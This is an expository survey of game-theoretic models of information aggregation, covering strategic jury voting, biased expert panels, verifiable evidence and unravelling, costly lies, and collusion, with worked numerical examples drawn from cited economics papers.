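As Kattwinkel and Winter (2024) recount in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in 1996 that honest voting is often not an equilibrium. This can happen even when all the jurors want the same verdict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only when it is pivotal, that is, when the other votes are exactly one short of the number required. He should therefore vote as if his vote were pivotal, taking into account that this would tell him a lot about the other jurors' clues.

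Suppose there are nine jurors, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror has a clue that is right with probability 2/3. Every juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence, and expects the others to vote as their clues suggest. If a conviction takes five votes, a juror's vote decides the verdict only when the other eight split four to four. Their clues then cancel out, so he does best to follow his own. If a conviction takes seven votes, his vote decides the verdict only when six of the others vote guilty and two don't. Even if his own clue points to innocence, the guilty clues then lead by six to three, which makes guilt eight times as likely as innocence, so he votes guilty.

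A unanimity rule makes this much worse. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring jurors to be unanimous can raise the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. If the nine jurors voted honestly under this rule, they would convict about one in 20,000 innocent defendants. But each juror knows that his vote matters only if the other eight have all voted guilty. In the equilibrium where all jurors use the same strategy and their votes depend on their clues, a juror whose clue points to innocence still votes guilty 77% of the time. The jury then convicts 22% of innocent defendants and acquits 51% of guilty ones. Under simple majority rule, both figures are 14%. Adding jurors doesn't solve the problem, because the two error rates under unanimity approach 25% and 50% as the jury grows.

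These jurors vote without talking first. If they shared their clues before voting, they would all agree on the verdict and could vote for it under any voting rule. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) credits Coughlan with showing in 2000 that discussion before the vote leads to a good decision when the jurors have similar preferences.

Large electorates can reach the right outcome even when voters' preferences differ. In a 1997 paper, Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied voters who each have a clue about which of two candidates is more competent, and who lean towards one or the other to different degrees. Partisans vote the same way regardless of their clue, while swing voters follow theirs. As the electorate grows, the share of swing voters shrinks towards zero, but their number keeps rising. If only one voter in a hundred is a swing voter, an electorate of a million still contains 10,000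 people who vote according to their clues. The electorate therefore makes the choice it would have made if every voter had known the facts, though this can fail if nobody knows how preferences are distributed.

This doesn't help a decision-maker whose goals differ from the voters'. But Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2009) found in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* that she can get a large group to reveal what it knows by committing to distort her decision slightly. The distortion she needs shrinks to zero as the group grows.

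In one such scheme, 1,001 experts each have a clue that is right with probability 2/3, and all of them want the decision maker to accept a proposal whatever the facts are. She promises to follow the majority report 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, she picks one expert at random, accepts if his report matches the majority of the others, and rejects if it doesn't. An expert with a low clue has about a 2/3 chance of matching the others if he is honest and a 1/3 chance if he lies. She picks him in only about one case in 100,000, so honesty raises the chance of acceptance by about one in 300,000. But a lie can change the majority only if the other 1,000 experts split evenly, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion trillion, so he still does better by being honest.

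### When each expert holds a different piece

That scheme relies on cross-checking, with each expert's clue helping to predict what the others will say. It can't work if the experts know about unrelated things. For example, a marketing manager may know the demand for a new product while a production manager knows its cost, and neither report can be used to check the other. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies what a decision-maker can learn from such experts if they share a bias towards acceptance.

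In their example, two experts each see an independent signal that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the decision-maker accepts, she gets the sum of the two signals and each expert gets that sum plus 3. If she rejects, everyone gets 0. The experts therefore always want her to accept. A single expert who knew both signals would say whatever made her accept, so she would learn nothing and her expected payoff would be 0.

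When each expert knows only one signal, she can do better by committing to this rule:

- If the reports add up to 0, she accepts.
- If they add up to 1 or 2, she accepts with probability 1/3.
- If they add up to less than 0, she rejects.

The table shows what happens to an expert whose signal is −1, if the other expert is honest.

| Other expert's signal | True total | Value of acceptance to him | Chance of acceptance if he reports −1 | If he reports 0 | If he reports 1 |
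|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| His expected payoff | | | 1 | 1 | 8/9 |

If he claims 0, he gains an acceptance worth 2 when the other signal is 0, but loses two thirds of an acceptance worth 3 when it is 1. These cancel out, so he gains nothing by lying. An expert whose signal is 0 expects 13/9 whether he tells the truth or claims 1, and less if he claims −1. An expert whose signal is 1 does best to tell the truth.

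The decision-maker gets nothing from accepting when the total is 0. The total is 1 with probability 2/9 and 2 with probability 1/9, and she accepts a third of the time in both cases. Her expected payoff is therefore

(1/3)(2/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2) = 4/27

or about 0.148. If she could see the signals herself, it would be 4/9, three times as much.

She can raise her payoff to 10/63, or about 0.159, with a rule that depends on the individual reports as well as their total. She accepts for certain if one expert reports −1 and the other 1. If both report 0, she accepts with probability 3/7. This doesn't change her payoff, because the total is 0, but it makes a false report of 0 less attractive. She can therefore accept with probability 5/7 when one expert reports 0 and the other 1. She rejects in all other cases, including when both report 1, even though everyone gains most from acceptance in that case.

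### Why too much agreement leads to rejection

Best and colleagues then let the number of experts grow while keeping the total amount of information fixed, so each expert's piece becomes smaller. The state is the sum of all the pieces. In a very large group, the state follows a bell curve, which can be scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the decision-maker's payoff from accepting is the state, while each expert's payoff is the state plus 1. The experts want her to accept whenever the state is above −1, but she wants to accept only when it is above 0.

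Her best rule is to accept the proposal if the reported state lies between two limits, about −0.51 and 1.96 in this example, and reject it otherwise. So she rejects the proposal when the experts agree too strongly in their reports that it is good.

In a large group, an expert who exaggerates raises the reported state very slightly. This can change the decision maker's choice only at the two limits of the range she accepts. At the lower limit, it turns a rejection into an acceptance, which he wants, and at the upper limit it does the reverse. The state is about six times as likely to be near the lower limit, but acceptance is worth about six times as much to him at the upper one. The two effects balance, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

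The decision maker loses little by punishing the experts with a rejection when their reports put the state very high. Honest reports rarely do so, but lying upward makes such reports many times more likely. Rejection also hurts the experts most there, because that is where they most want acceptance. In the example, she gives up the best 2.5% of proposals, which lets her reject another 15% that the experts would have wanted accepted and she wouldn't. Her expected payoff is about 0.29, compared with 0.24 if she let the experts have their way and 0.40 if she knew the state.

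She can't close the rest of the gap by consulting more experts. Rejection is her only punishment, and to deter more lies she must reject proposals over a wider range of good states. Before the lower limit reaches 0, she would lose more from rejecting good proposals than she would gain from avoiding bad ones. If she instead wanted to accept only when the state was above about 0.62, she could do no better than reject every proposal.

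This result depends on the total amount of information being fixed. If every new expert added a new piece of the same size, the total would vary more and more, but the range in dispute would stay the same width. With 10,000 such experts, the total would fall between −1 and 0 only about once in 250 cases, so she would lose almost nothing by letting the experts have their way. Whether a large group solves the problem of bias therefore depends on whether new members bring new information or only split up what the group already knew.

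The experts need not all have the same bias. Best and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups that both lean towards acceptance, with biases of 0.1 and 0.3. They find that the decision-maker should use the average report from each group, giving more weight to the less biased group, but should still reject if both averages are very high. Chwe showed in 2010 that when experts' interests conflict with one another, a rule under which more favourable votes can lead to rejection may also be best.

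Wolinsky (2002) had earlier studied experts who share a bias and hold independent pieces of information. Each expert receives one of only two possible signals and can withhold evidence but not forge it. The best decision rule in this setting can accept in several separate ranges and reject in between. The decision-maker may also benefit from controlling which experts talk to each other. A survey, *Learning from Experts* (2008), describes a model in which she divides the experts into groups whose members can talk only to each other, and each group makes a single report. She then learns more than the experts would like her to.

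### Acquitting after a unanimous vote

A rule against too much agreement can also help when each expert has a clue about the same fact. Kattwinkel and Winter study a lawmaker designing a voting rule for jurors who are more eager to convict than she is. They point out that ancient Jewish law had a rule against too much agreement. In death penalty cases, the Talmud required the court to acquit a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty.

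Their numerical example again has nine jurors whose clues are right two thirds of the time. The lawmaker wants a conviction if at least five clues point to guilt, while the jurors want one if at least three do. These thresholds follow if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the lawmaker gains 1 from convicting a guilty defendant and loses 1 from convicting an innocent one, and the jurors gain 16 and lose 1 in the same two cases.

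| Number of guilty votes that leads to a conviction | Do the jurors vote honestly? | Lawmaker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | No | 0.355 if they did |
| 3 or more | Yes | 0.184 |
| 4 to 8 | Yes | 0.291 |

Under the last rule, there are two cases in which a juror with an innocent clue can change the verdict by lying. If exactly three others vote guilty, his lie brings about a conviction that he wants, and this possibility raises his expected payoff from lying by 0.182. If all eight others vote guilty, his lie makes the vote unanimous and frees a defendant who is almost certainly guilty, which lowers his expected payoff by 0.208. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so he votes honestly. The lawmaker can raise her payoff very slightly, to 0.293, by also acquitting in about 4% of the cases with exactly four guilty votes.

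Kattwinkel and Winter prove that a rule with a lower and an upper limit is always among the best she can choose. But the upper limit isn't always needed, because it can be best to let the jurors have their way if they are only slightly too eager.

Here the conflict does disappear in a large group, because each juror adds a new clue. With 101 jurors, the lawmaker would want at least 51 guilty clues to convict, and the jurors would want at least 49. They would disagree about the verdict only about once in 1,900 trials.

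### When the decision-maker can't bind herself

A rule that acquits after a unanimous guilty vote works only if the lawmaker commits to it in advance. If nine honest jurors all vote guilty, guilt is 512 times as likely as innocence, and a lawmaker who could change the rule at that point would convict. The large-group rule of Best and colleagues also requires commitment.

Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders* (later retitled *Communication as Voting*), studies a decision-maker who sees how many experts approve of a proposal and is then free to accept or reject it. One application is a non-binding shareholder vote that advises a manager on an acquisition. In the simplest version, both the shareholders and the manager lose 1 if the acquisition turns out badly. If it turns out well, the shareholders gain 1 and the manager gains t, which is more than 1. Each shareholder has a clue,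 which is favourable with probability 2/3 if the acquisition is good and 1/3 if it is bad.

Let L be the odds that the acquisition is good when one shareholder's vote is pivotal, before taking his own clue into account. A favourable clue doubles these odds, so he will approve only if 2L is at least 1. If he votes honestly, a vote against halves the odds, and the manager must then want to reject, which requires L/2 to be less than 1/t. Both conditions can hold only if

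t < 4

Levit and Malenko (2011) and Battaglini (2017) found that this is all that matters in a large group. The manager learns nothing above the limit, but below it there are equilibria in which the votes are almost honest and she learns nearly everything.

Chen adds a third possibility, a mediocre acquisition that only the manager wants, perhaps because she enjoys running a bigger company. Suppose there are 1,000 shareholders, and half of their clues are favourable when the acquisition is mediocre. If they voted honestly, the manager could expect about 667 approvals for a good acquisition, 500 for a mediocre one and 333 for a bad one. She would go ahead if more than about 415 shareholders approved. A shareholder's vote would then matter only if about 415 others approved, which practically rules out a good acquisition. He would then want her to reject the acquisition even if his own clue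 is favourable, so he votes against it and honest voting breaks down.

In the equilibria that remain, a shareholder never approves with an unfavourable clue and rarely approves with a favourable one. However many shareholders there are, the expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit, and the manager goes ahead once she sees a few. She now learns almost nothing from a vote against, so it no longer halves the odds, and the condition becomes t < 2. If t is between 2 and 4, even the smallest chance of a mediocre acquisition destroys all communication once the group is large enough. If t is below 2, some information still gets through when mediocre acquisitions are unlikely enough. But the manager still makes mistakes even about good and bad acquisitions, where she and the shareholders want the same thing, and adding more shareholders cannot eliminate these mistakes.

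If she could commit to a decision rule in advance, she could get the outcome she wants in a large group. In Chen's solution, she chooses at random between two majority rules. One gives her the decisions she wants if the shareholders are honest. The other gives them a reason to be honest by creating a second situation in which a single vote matters.

### Experts who collude

A penalty for too much agreement works only if the experts can't coordinate. In the example with two signals, the experts could agree to always report 0, and the decision maker would always accept. The nine jurors could share their clues and arrange to cast exactly six guilty votes whenever they wanted a conviction. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Ali and Bohren (2019), who found that when more votes for an option can count against it, banning deliberation can help the rule's designer.

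*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies collusion between experts who all know the state. The experts report to a neutral platform, which recommends one of two actions to the decision-maker. If fewer than half of the experts can collude, the platform can follow the majority report, and no coalition can change its recommendation. The platform can then carry out any plan that makes the decision-maker at least as well off as ignoring the advice, whatever the experts want. But on the internet one person can create many accounts, so coalitions may not stay below half.

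Larger coalitions make the experts' preferences matter again. Suppose four inspectors know whether a plant is safe, and any two may collude if both of them gain. One inspector always favours a licence and one always opposes it. The other two agree with the decision-maker that only a safe plant should have one. If the reports split two against two, the decision-maker can't tell which pair lied and tosses a coin. When the plant is unsafe, only the inspector who always favours a licence would gain from the coin toss, so he can't find a partner. When the plant is safe, only the inspector who always opposes a licence would gain, so he can't find a partner either. The decision-maker therefore always learns the truth.

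The crossfire effect also arises when a coalition replaces each extremist. Suppose that two inspectors always favour a licence and two always oppose it. The supporters can claim that an unsafe plant is safe, and the opponents can claim that a safe plant is unsafe. Either lie produces the same two-against-two split in the reports. The chance of a licence after this split must be no higher than for an unsafe plant, to deter the supporters from lying, and no lower than for a safe plant, to deter the opponents. The platform therefore can't recommend licences for safe plants more often than for unsafe ones, so its recommendations are of no use to the decision-maker.

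Four inspectors who all favour a licence would be easier to handle. The platform could require all four to say the plant was safe before recommending a licence. A coalition could then get a licence for an unsafe plant only if it included all four.

The number of possible coalitions grows very quickly with the number of experts, but Arieli and colleagues show that comparing the states two at a time is enough, and a computer can do this efficiently. They extend this result to experts who each know only part of the facts, provided that an expert's wishes don't depend on whom he colludes with. This condition can fail, for example, when five experts each hold a clue of 0 or 1 and all want the action that matches the majority of the clues. If the first three hold 0 and the last two hold 1, the first expert wants action 0 when he colludes with the second and third, but action 1 when he colludes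 with the fourth and fifth, because he then sees two clues of 1 against his own 0.

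## Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

So far the reports have mostly been cheap talk. Suppose instead that an expert holds documents that prove the state, which he can withhold but not forge. The usual reason for ruling out forgery is that the penalty, if it is discovered, is too large to risk. Economists call these settings persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes them as games where sellers influence buyers with verifiable information.

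### Why silence gives one expert away

Suppose the decision-maker consults only a hawk, and the state is again uniform between 0 and 1. If the hawk never showed his documents, she would choose ½. He would then do better by showing them in any state above ½. Once she expects that, she infers from silence that the state is below ½ and chooses ¼. The hawk then also shows his documents in states between ¼ and ½, so she lowers her choice after silence again. This repeats until she responds to silence by choosing 0, and the hawk shows his documents in every state above 0. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) traces this argument, called unravelling, to papers by Grossman and Hart in 1980 and Milgrom in 1981.

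It works however biased the hawk is. Even an extremist, who would tell her nothing in cheap talk, ends up revealing everything he knows. He can't gain by being vague. If he proves only that the state is at least 0.3, she can assume it is exactly 0.3, because he would have proved more if he could.

But this argument works only if the decision-maker knows that the hawk has the documents and draws the worst conclusion for him when he doesn't show them. She also has to know which conclusion that is. If he were equally likely to be a dove, silence could mean a low state that a hawk was hiding or a high state that a dove was hiding. If experts of both kinds want to move the decision as far as they can, there is an equilibrium in which she chooses ½ after silence and learns the state only half the time.

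A credulous decision-maker does badly because she treats silence as no news and stays at ½. A hawk with a bias of 1/12 hides states between 1/3 and ½ from her. If the bias is ¼ or more, the hawk hides every state below ½, and the decision-maker's expected loss is 1/24, half her loss with no advice.

### Opposition in place of scepticism

If a dove also has the documents, he shows them in every state that the hawk wants to hide, because a decision of ½ is too high for him there. The hawk shows them in states above ½. The credulous decision-maker therefore learns the state every time.

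Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for strategic sophistication and prior knowledge of the facts. This is because whenever she is about to make a wrong decision, some expert would gain by showing her the truth. This result rests on three assumptions.

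One condition is that every possible mistake hurts at least one expert. With a hawk and a dove on a single scale this is always true, however large their biases, so even the two extremists of the crossfire effect now reveal everything. With more than one dimension it can fail. For example, neither the general nor the admiral would correct the overspending in their side deal. Adding a treasury official with a bias of (−1, −1) solves the problem, because the three biases then cancel out and no error can please all three.

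According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition among experts can also remove the need for sophisticated scepticism when the decision-maker is trying to advance the experts' own welfare. If she wants the largest total payoff for them, a wrong decision lowers that total, so at least one expert must lose by it. In other settings, Milgrom and Roberts find that she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

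The argument also assumes that the expert who would gain from the truth can prove it. If only the hawk has the documents and the state is 0.3, the dove can protest that ½ is too high but can't prove it, so the decision maker still needs to be sceptical of the hawk.

Finally, the decision-maker must understand the evidence she sees. She doesn't have to know who is biased or why, and neither expert has to show her everything. Suppose there are ten test results, six of them good. The hawk shows her the six and the dove shows her the other four, so she ends up with all ten. With two hawks, she would see only the six good results.

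### How little proof is enough

The documents discussed so far prove the exact state. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study experts who speak in turn and can prove much less. They look for rules that lead the decision-maker to the truth even if she knows very little about the experts' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is needed when she knows only that those preferences conflict.

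In a simple case, the hawk first names a number. If it is false, the dove can disprove it and name another, which the decision-maker then believes. Otherwise the decision-maker believes the hawk. Suppose the state is 0.5 and the hawk says 0.8. The dove disproves this and names the number he likes best, which is below 0.5. The hawk would have done better by saying 0.5, which the dove could not have disproved, so he tells the truth.

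The dove only needs to be able to show that an exaggeration is false, not to prove what the state is. If the hawk claims that the enemy has twelve submarines, a photograph of one of them in a scrapyard is enough to disprove it. The rule works for biases of any size, but it fails with two hawks, because the second hawk would leave an exaggeration alone or replace it with a bigger one.

The experts' interests don't always have to be opposed. An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), shows that full revelation can occur in equilibrium even when experts can prove very little, under weak assumptions about what they want.

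### Checking one skill out of two

The decision-maker may be able to check some claims herself. In an example from *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm interviews a programmer who knows his own skill at maths, x, and at coding, y. The firm considers each skill equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The programmer wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible, and the firm has time to test only one skill.

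If the firm chooses the test, it learns one of the candidate's skills and nothing about the other, and its expected squared error is 1/12. If the firm lets the candidate choose, he takes the test he is better at, so the firm also learns that his other skill is lower, and the error falls to 1/24.

The firm can do better still by choosing the test at random, with odds that he sets. It asks him for the share of his total skill that is maths,

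p = x/(x + y)

and gives him the maths test with probability p. Suppose x is 0.6 and y is 0.2, so the honest answer is ¾. If he gives it, the firm can work out both skills from either test, because it knows their ratio. If he says ½ instead, a maths test makes the firm think that his total is 1.2, and a coding test makes it think 0.4. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.8, which is the truth. No other answer does better, so he has no reason to lie and the firm learns everything.

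He gains nothing on average from honesty either, since a lie turns a certain 0.8 into a gamble with the same average. A candidate who dislikes risk is therefore better off telling the truth. A candidate who gains more from a very good impression than he loses from a bad one, perhaps because only outstanding candidates get the job, will lie.

Carroll and Egorov show more generally that full learning is possible if the payoff from seeming better at one skill never grows as the other skill rises (a submodular payoff). If it always grows (strictly supermodular), no rule for choosing a single test can reveal everything. They assume that the firm commits to its testing rule in advance. This assumption is mild in the programmer example, because the firm learns everything from either test if he is honest.

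### When silence may be innocent

Unravelling stops if the expert might have nothing to show. Suppose a hawk, who wants the highest decision he can get, has the documents with probability ½ and can't prove it when he lacks them. He may then be silent because he has no documents, so the decision-maker can't treat silence as proof that the state is the lowest possible. In equilibrium he hides every state below 0.414, and she chooses 0.414 when he is silent. Even if he has the documents 99% of the time, he can hide states below 1/11.

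Adding a second expert changes what the decision-maker can infer when an expert shows her nothing. In the table, each expert independently has a ½ chance of having the same documents. Hawks want the highest decision and doves want the lowest. A sceptical decision-maker takes account of what the experts would hide, while a credulous one chooses ½ whenever nobody shows her anything.

| Panel | What the experts hide from a sceptic | Sceptic's expected loss | Credulous decision-maker's expected loss |
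|---|---|---|---|
| One hawk | States below 0.414 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Two hawks | States below 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| A hawk and a dove | Hawk: below ½; dove: above ½ | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The sceptic does best with two hawks and the credulous decision-maker does best with a hawk and a dove, however likely the experts are to have the documents. If each expert lacks them with probability r, either decision-maker loses r/12 with a hawk and a dove. With two hawks, the sceptic loses r²/(3(1 + r)²), which is always less than r/12, and the credulous decision-maker loses (1 + r²)/24, which is always more.

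When the sceptic consults a hawk and a dove, only one of them is willing to reveal any given state, so she depends on that one having the documents. With two hawks, either can reveal a high state if he has the documents. If both are silent, she can be fairly confident that the state is low, so a hawk has less to gain by hiding a low state. When a dove is present, silence may also mean that he is hiding a high state. Silence then makes a high state seem more likely than it would with two hawks, so the hawk hides low states more often.

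Kartik and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when experts share their evidence and disclosure is free. Each expert discloses more when paired with a like-minded expert and less when paired with an opposed one. They conclude that some decision-makers would do better with one expert than with an opposed pair. In the table's example, no decision-maker would, because the pair reveals every state at least as often as either expert would alone. But if the hawk has the documents 90% of the time and the dove only 10%, adding the dove leads the hawk to hide states up to 0.25 instead of 0.24, and the dove usually lacks the documents to reveal the additional hidden states. A decision-maker who cared mainly about that narrow range would be better off without him. With squared losses, adding him still helps slightly, reducing her loss from 0.0192 to 0.0188.

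Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found that adding experts can hurt the decision-maker only if some expert's payoff doesn't simply rise or fall with her decision, as when he prefers an intermediate decision. Kartik and colleagues argue that this also depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

### When disclosure or concealment is costly

Preparing evidence can be expensive. A firm in a lawsuit pays lawyers to sort through its files, and a company that publishes its accounts also informs its rivals. Hiding evidence can be expensive too. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

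Kartik and colleagues study how these costs affect experts who may each have an independent clue about a yes-or-no fact, or no clue. Each expert wants the decision-maker's probability of "yes" to be either as high or as low as possible.

If disclosure and concealment are both free, a second expert makes no difference to what the first one discloses. When the first expert is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, silence leaves the decision-maker with the same probability he holds. He has no reason to expect another expert's evidence to raise or lower her probability on average, so he behaves as if he were alone. She gains from the second expert only because she hears more evidence.

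A disclosure cost changes this, because one expert's disclosure then discourages the other's. Suppose a hawk has a clue that makes "yes" 70% likely, and his silence would leave her probability at 31%. Showing the clue gains him 0.39, so he will show it even at a cost of 0.36. Now suppose another source will reveal the fact half the time. If he stays silent, he expects her probability to average about 50%, because he thinks the truth is probably on his side. Showing the clue now gains him only about 0.20, which is less than the cost, so he keeps quiet and relies on the other source.

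When concealment is costly, the effect reverses, and one expert's disclosure encourages the other's. Suppose his clue makes "yes" only 30% likely, his silence would leave her at 45%, and hiding the clue costs him 0.10. If he is the only source, he hides it, since he gains 0.15. If another source will reveal the clue half the time, he expects silence to leave her at about 37% on average. Hiding the clue then gains him less than it costs, so he discloses it.

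In both cases the expert expects further evidence to move her towards what he believes. This is true of both doves and hawks, so it doesn't matter whether the two experts are allies or opponents. The result differs from free-riding because an expert may rely on evidence from an opponent.

When concealing evidence is costly, the decision-maker always gains from a second expert, who brings his own evidence and makes the first more forthcoming. But a second expert can leave her worse off if disclosure is costly instead. In an example from the paper, "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each expert has a clue 80% of the time. Thirty percent of these clues are conclusive, and the rest are right 70% of the time. The cost of disclosure is 0.36.

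- A hawk on his own shows every clue that favours "yes", and her expected loss is 0.1864.
- If she adds a dove, each expert shows only conclusive clues in his own favour, and her loss rises to 0.19.

The difference is small. If she expected the hawk to show a weaker clue, he would gain only about 0.001 by withholding it. Once she expects him to withhold it, his silence looks less suspicious and he strongly prefers to keep quiet. Raising the cost to 0.38 can even help her, because there is then an equilibrium in which the dove gives up entirely and the hawk goes back to showing all his favourable clues.

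The example shows that an opposed expert can do harm, but not that this is common. Litigation has high disclosure costs, so Kartik and colleagues present the example as a caution for arguments that adversarial legal procedures bring out more information. They add that two like-minded experts can also be worse than one. These results assume that an expert's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision maker's probability. With some other payoffs, disclosure costs make experts encourage each other to disclose.

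### Experts who choose the tests

An expert who can't hide or forge a result may still influence what evidence exists by choosing the test. Suppose a plant is safe with probability 0.4, and the decision-maker grants a licence if the plant is at least as likely to be safe as not. A supporter of the plant chooses a test and must publish the result. With a perfectly accurate test, the plant would get a licence 40% of the time. Suppose the supporter instead chooses a lax test that passes every safe plant and two thirds of unsafe ones. Half of the plants that pass are safe, so a pass is enough for a licence, and the plant gets one 80% of the time. The decision-maker does no better than if she refused every licence.

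An opponent can undo this by adding another test. If he takes the plants that passed and certifies half of the safe ones beyond doubt, each of the others has only a one-in-three chance of being safe, and she refuses them. The supporter can then add a test that gets some of those approved. As long as any doubt remains, one side gains from another test, so the process ends only when she knows which plants are safe. This assumes that each side can always add any test to what the other has revealed. A second supporter would have no reason to add to the lax test.

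Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) studied competition between experts who choose tests and can commit to reporting the results truthfully. Kartik and colleagues list this paper among several that support the view that competition helps the decision-maker.

If the results are private and the experts can lie about them, a single supporter would report a pass every time, so the decision-maker would ignore him and refuse the licence. Two supporters can do better if both run the lax test and report separately, and she grants a licence only if both report a pass. A false report by just one of them then achieves nothing, so neither has a reason to lie. They get a licence 80% of the time, and she still gains nothing.

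In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) prove that this works for any two experts with identical preferences. In some equilibrium, both choose the test that one of them would choose if he could commit to honesty, and both report the result truthfully. They choose the same test so that she can catch either of them lying.

She still needs a disagreement action that deters both experts whatever the result was. Atakan and colleagues show that such an action always exists for the experts' favourite test, and that a belief within the range of the test's possible results justifies it. In one of their examples, there are two possible states, and the favourite test leaves her thinking that the second is either 30% or 60% likely. If the reports conflict, she acts as if it were 40% likely, and the experts dislike that action whichever result the test gave.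 Such an action may not exist for other tests. In the same example, the experts would lie about a perfectly accurate test.

The decision-maker can sometimes do better than in the experts' favourite equilibrium. In the licence example, the two supporters could also run the accurate test if she would refuse every licence after any other test. But Atakan and colleagues find that if the experts' favourite test would be uninformative whatever she believed beforehand, she learns nothing useful from them in any equilibrium.

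## Costly lies, rewards for investigation and payments for accuracy

In cheap talk, an expert can lie without penalty, while an expert whose only choice is to show or withhold documents can't lie at all. Many real lies fall between these two cases. An editor who exaggerates a little runs little risk, but a large exaggeration may bring a lawsuit or drive readers away.

### Lies that cost more the larger they are

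*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies reports of this kind from two opposed sources. The decision-maker has only two options, such as granting or refusing a licence for a plant. Suppose the state θ is the plant's safety margin, which beforehand follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A licence is worth θ to her, θ + 1 to a supporter of the plant and θ − 1 to an opponent, while a refusal is worth nothing to anyone. She therefore wants to license the plant if θ is zero or more. Both sources know θ, and a report that is wrong by d lowers the source's payoff by d².

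If she hears only the supporter, there is an equilibrium in which she grants the licence when he reports at least 0.39. He tells the truth about plants above 0.39 and below −0.39, and reports exactly 0.39 for every plant in between. Reporting 0.39 for a plant at −0.39 is a lie of 0.78, which costs him 0.61. The licence is worth the same amount to him, so he doesn't lie about worse plants. The plants he reports at 0.39 have an average margin of zero, so she is only just willing to grant the licence when she hears that report. Her expected loss, compared with knowing the state, is about 0.029.

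When the opponent is added, he and the supporter report at the same time. In the equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari study, the decision-maker adds the two reports and grants the licence if the sum is zero or more. The rule is this simple only because the two sources mirror each other. If the margin is above 0.39, blocking the licence would take such a large lie that the opponent would lose more by telling it than he would gain from the refusal. He tells the truth, so the supporter does too. The same holds below −0.39 with the roles reversed.

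Between those points, both sources randomise between the truth and exaggerations of different sizes, because if one source always told the same lie, the other could win with a slightly larger one. When the margin is 0.2, the opponent tells the truth about 80% of the time and the supporter only 20%. The supporter exaggerates even though the facts favour a licence, because a supporter who truthfully reported 0.2 would lose to an opponent who claimed −0.21.

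| True safety margin | Right decision | Chance of a licence, supporter alone | Chance of a licence, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Refuse | 100% | 4% |
| −0.2 | Refuse | 100% | 14% |
| −0.1 | Refuse | 100% | 29% |
| 0.1 | Grant | 100% | 71% |
| 0.2 | Grant | 100% | 86% |
| 0.3 | Grant | 100% | 96% |

The opponent prevents most of the mistakes about slightly unsafe plants and causes some new ones about slightly safe plants. On balance she gains a lot, and her expected loss falls to about 0.006.

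She gains more if lying is costly for the opponent. Suppose his lies cost him 100d². A refusal is worth at most 1 to him when the plant is safe, so he would never claim a margin below −0.1 for a safe plant, and she can be sure that a plant is unsafe if he does claim one. For plants above about 0.095, claiming a negative margin would cost him more than he would gain from a refusal. Since he never overstates the margin, a positive report from him proves that the plant is safe. Mistakes are then possible only between −0.1 and 0.095, and even if she got all of those cases wrong, she would lose less than 0.004. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that, for any fixed bias of the opponent, her loss shrinks to zero as the cost of his lies rises. The supporter's lies cost him no more than before, but he gains nothing from them once she can rely on the opponent.

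### When one source is enough

The comparison changes if she demands a higher report from the supporter. Suppose she grants a licence only if he reports at least 1. For any unsafe plant, he would lose more by that lie than he would gain from the licence. For a safe plant whose true level is below 1, he exaggerates up to 1 and gets the licence. She makes no mistakes, so adding an opponent could only do harm. In this example, she does better with the supporter alone whenever the minimum report she requires is above about 0.74.

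All these equilibria pass the standard tests of whether her beliefs are plausible. Sanesi and Vaccari therefore propose their own test, roughly that a report should not become much more convincing just because many states lead to it. With the bar at 1, she clearly prefers to grant the licence when she hears 1 but refuses it when she hears 0.99. If she treated the two reports alike, the supporter would say 0.99 to save a little, and the bar would keep falling until it reached 0.39. With two sources, the same test selects the equilibrium in the table.

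They acknowledge that this is an assumption about her beliefs and that other assumptions may be reasonable. Their case for competition depends on this assumption. A regulator who can publish a high standard and stick to it doesn't need the opponent.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) gives conditions under which costly falsification makes each expert reveal more when the others do. Under these conditions, adding experts doesn't leave the decision-maker worse off.

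### Better decisions can lower total welfare

So far we have counted only the decision-maker's losses. Sanesi and Vaccari also add up the payoffs of all three parties and subtract what the sources spend on lying. In their example, a licence is worth θ + 0.8 to the supporter and θ − 0.1 to the opponent, and the supporter's lies cost 17.5d². When he is the only source, the supporter gets a licence for every plant with θ above −0.1. Licensing plants between −0.1 and 0 is a mistake for the decision-maker, but the three payoffs add up to 3θ + 0.7, which is positive in that range. These licences add about 0.0219 to the total, and subtracting 0.0186 for the supporter's lies leaves a net gain of 0.0033.

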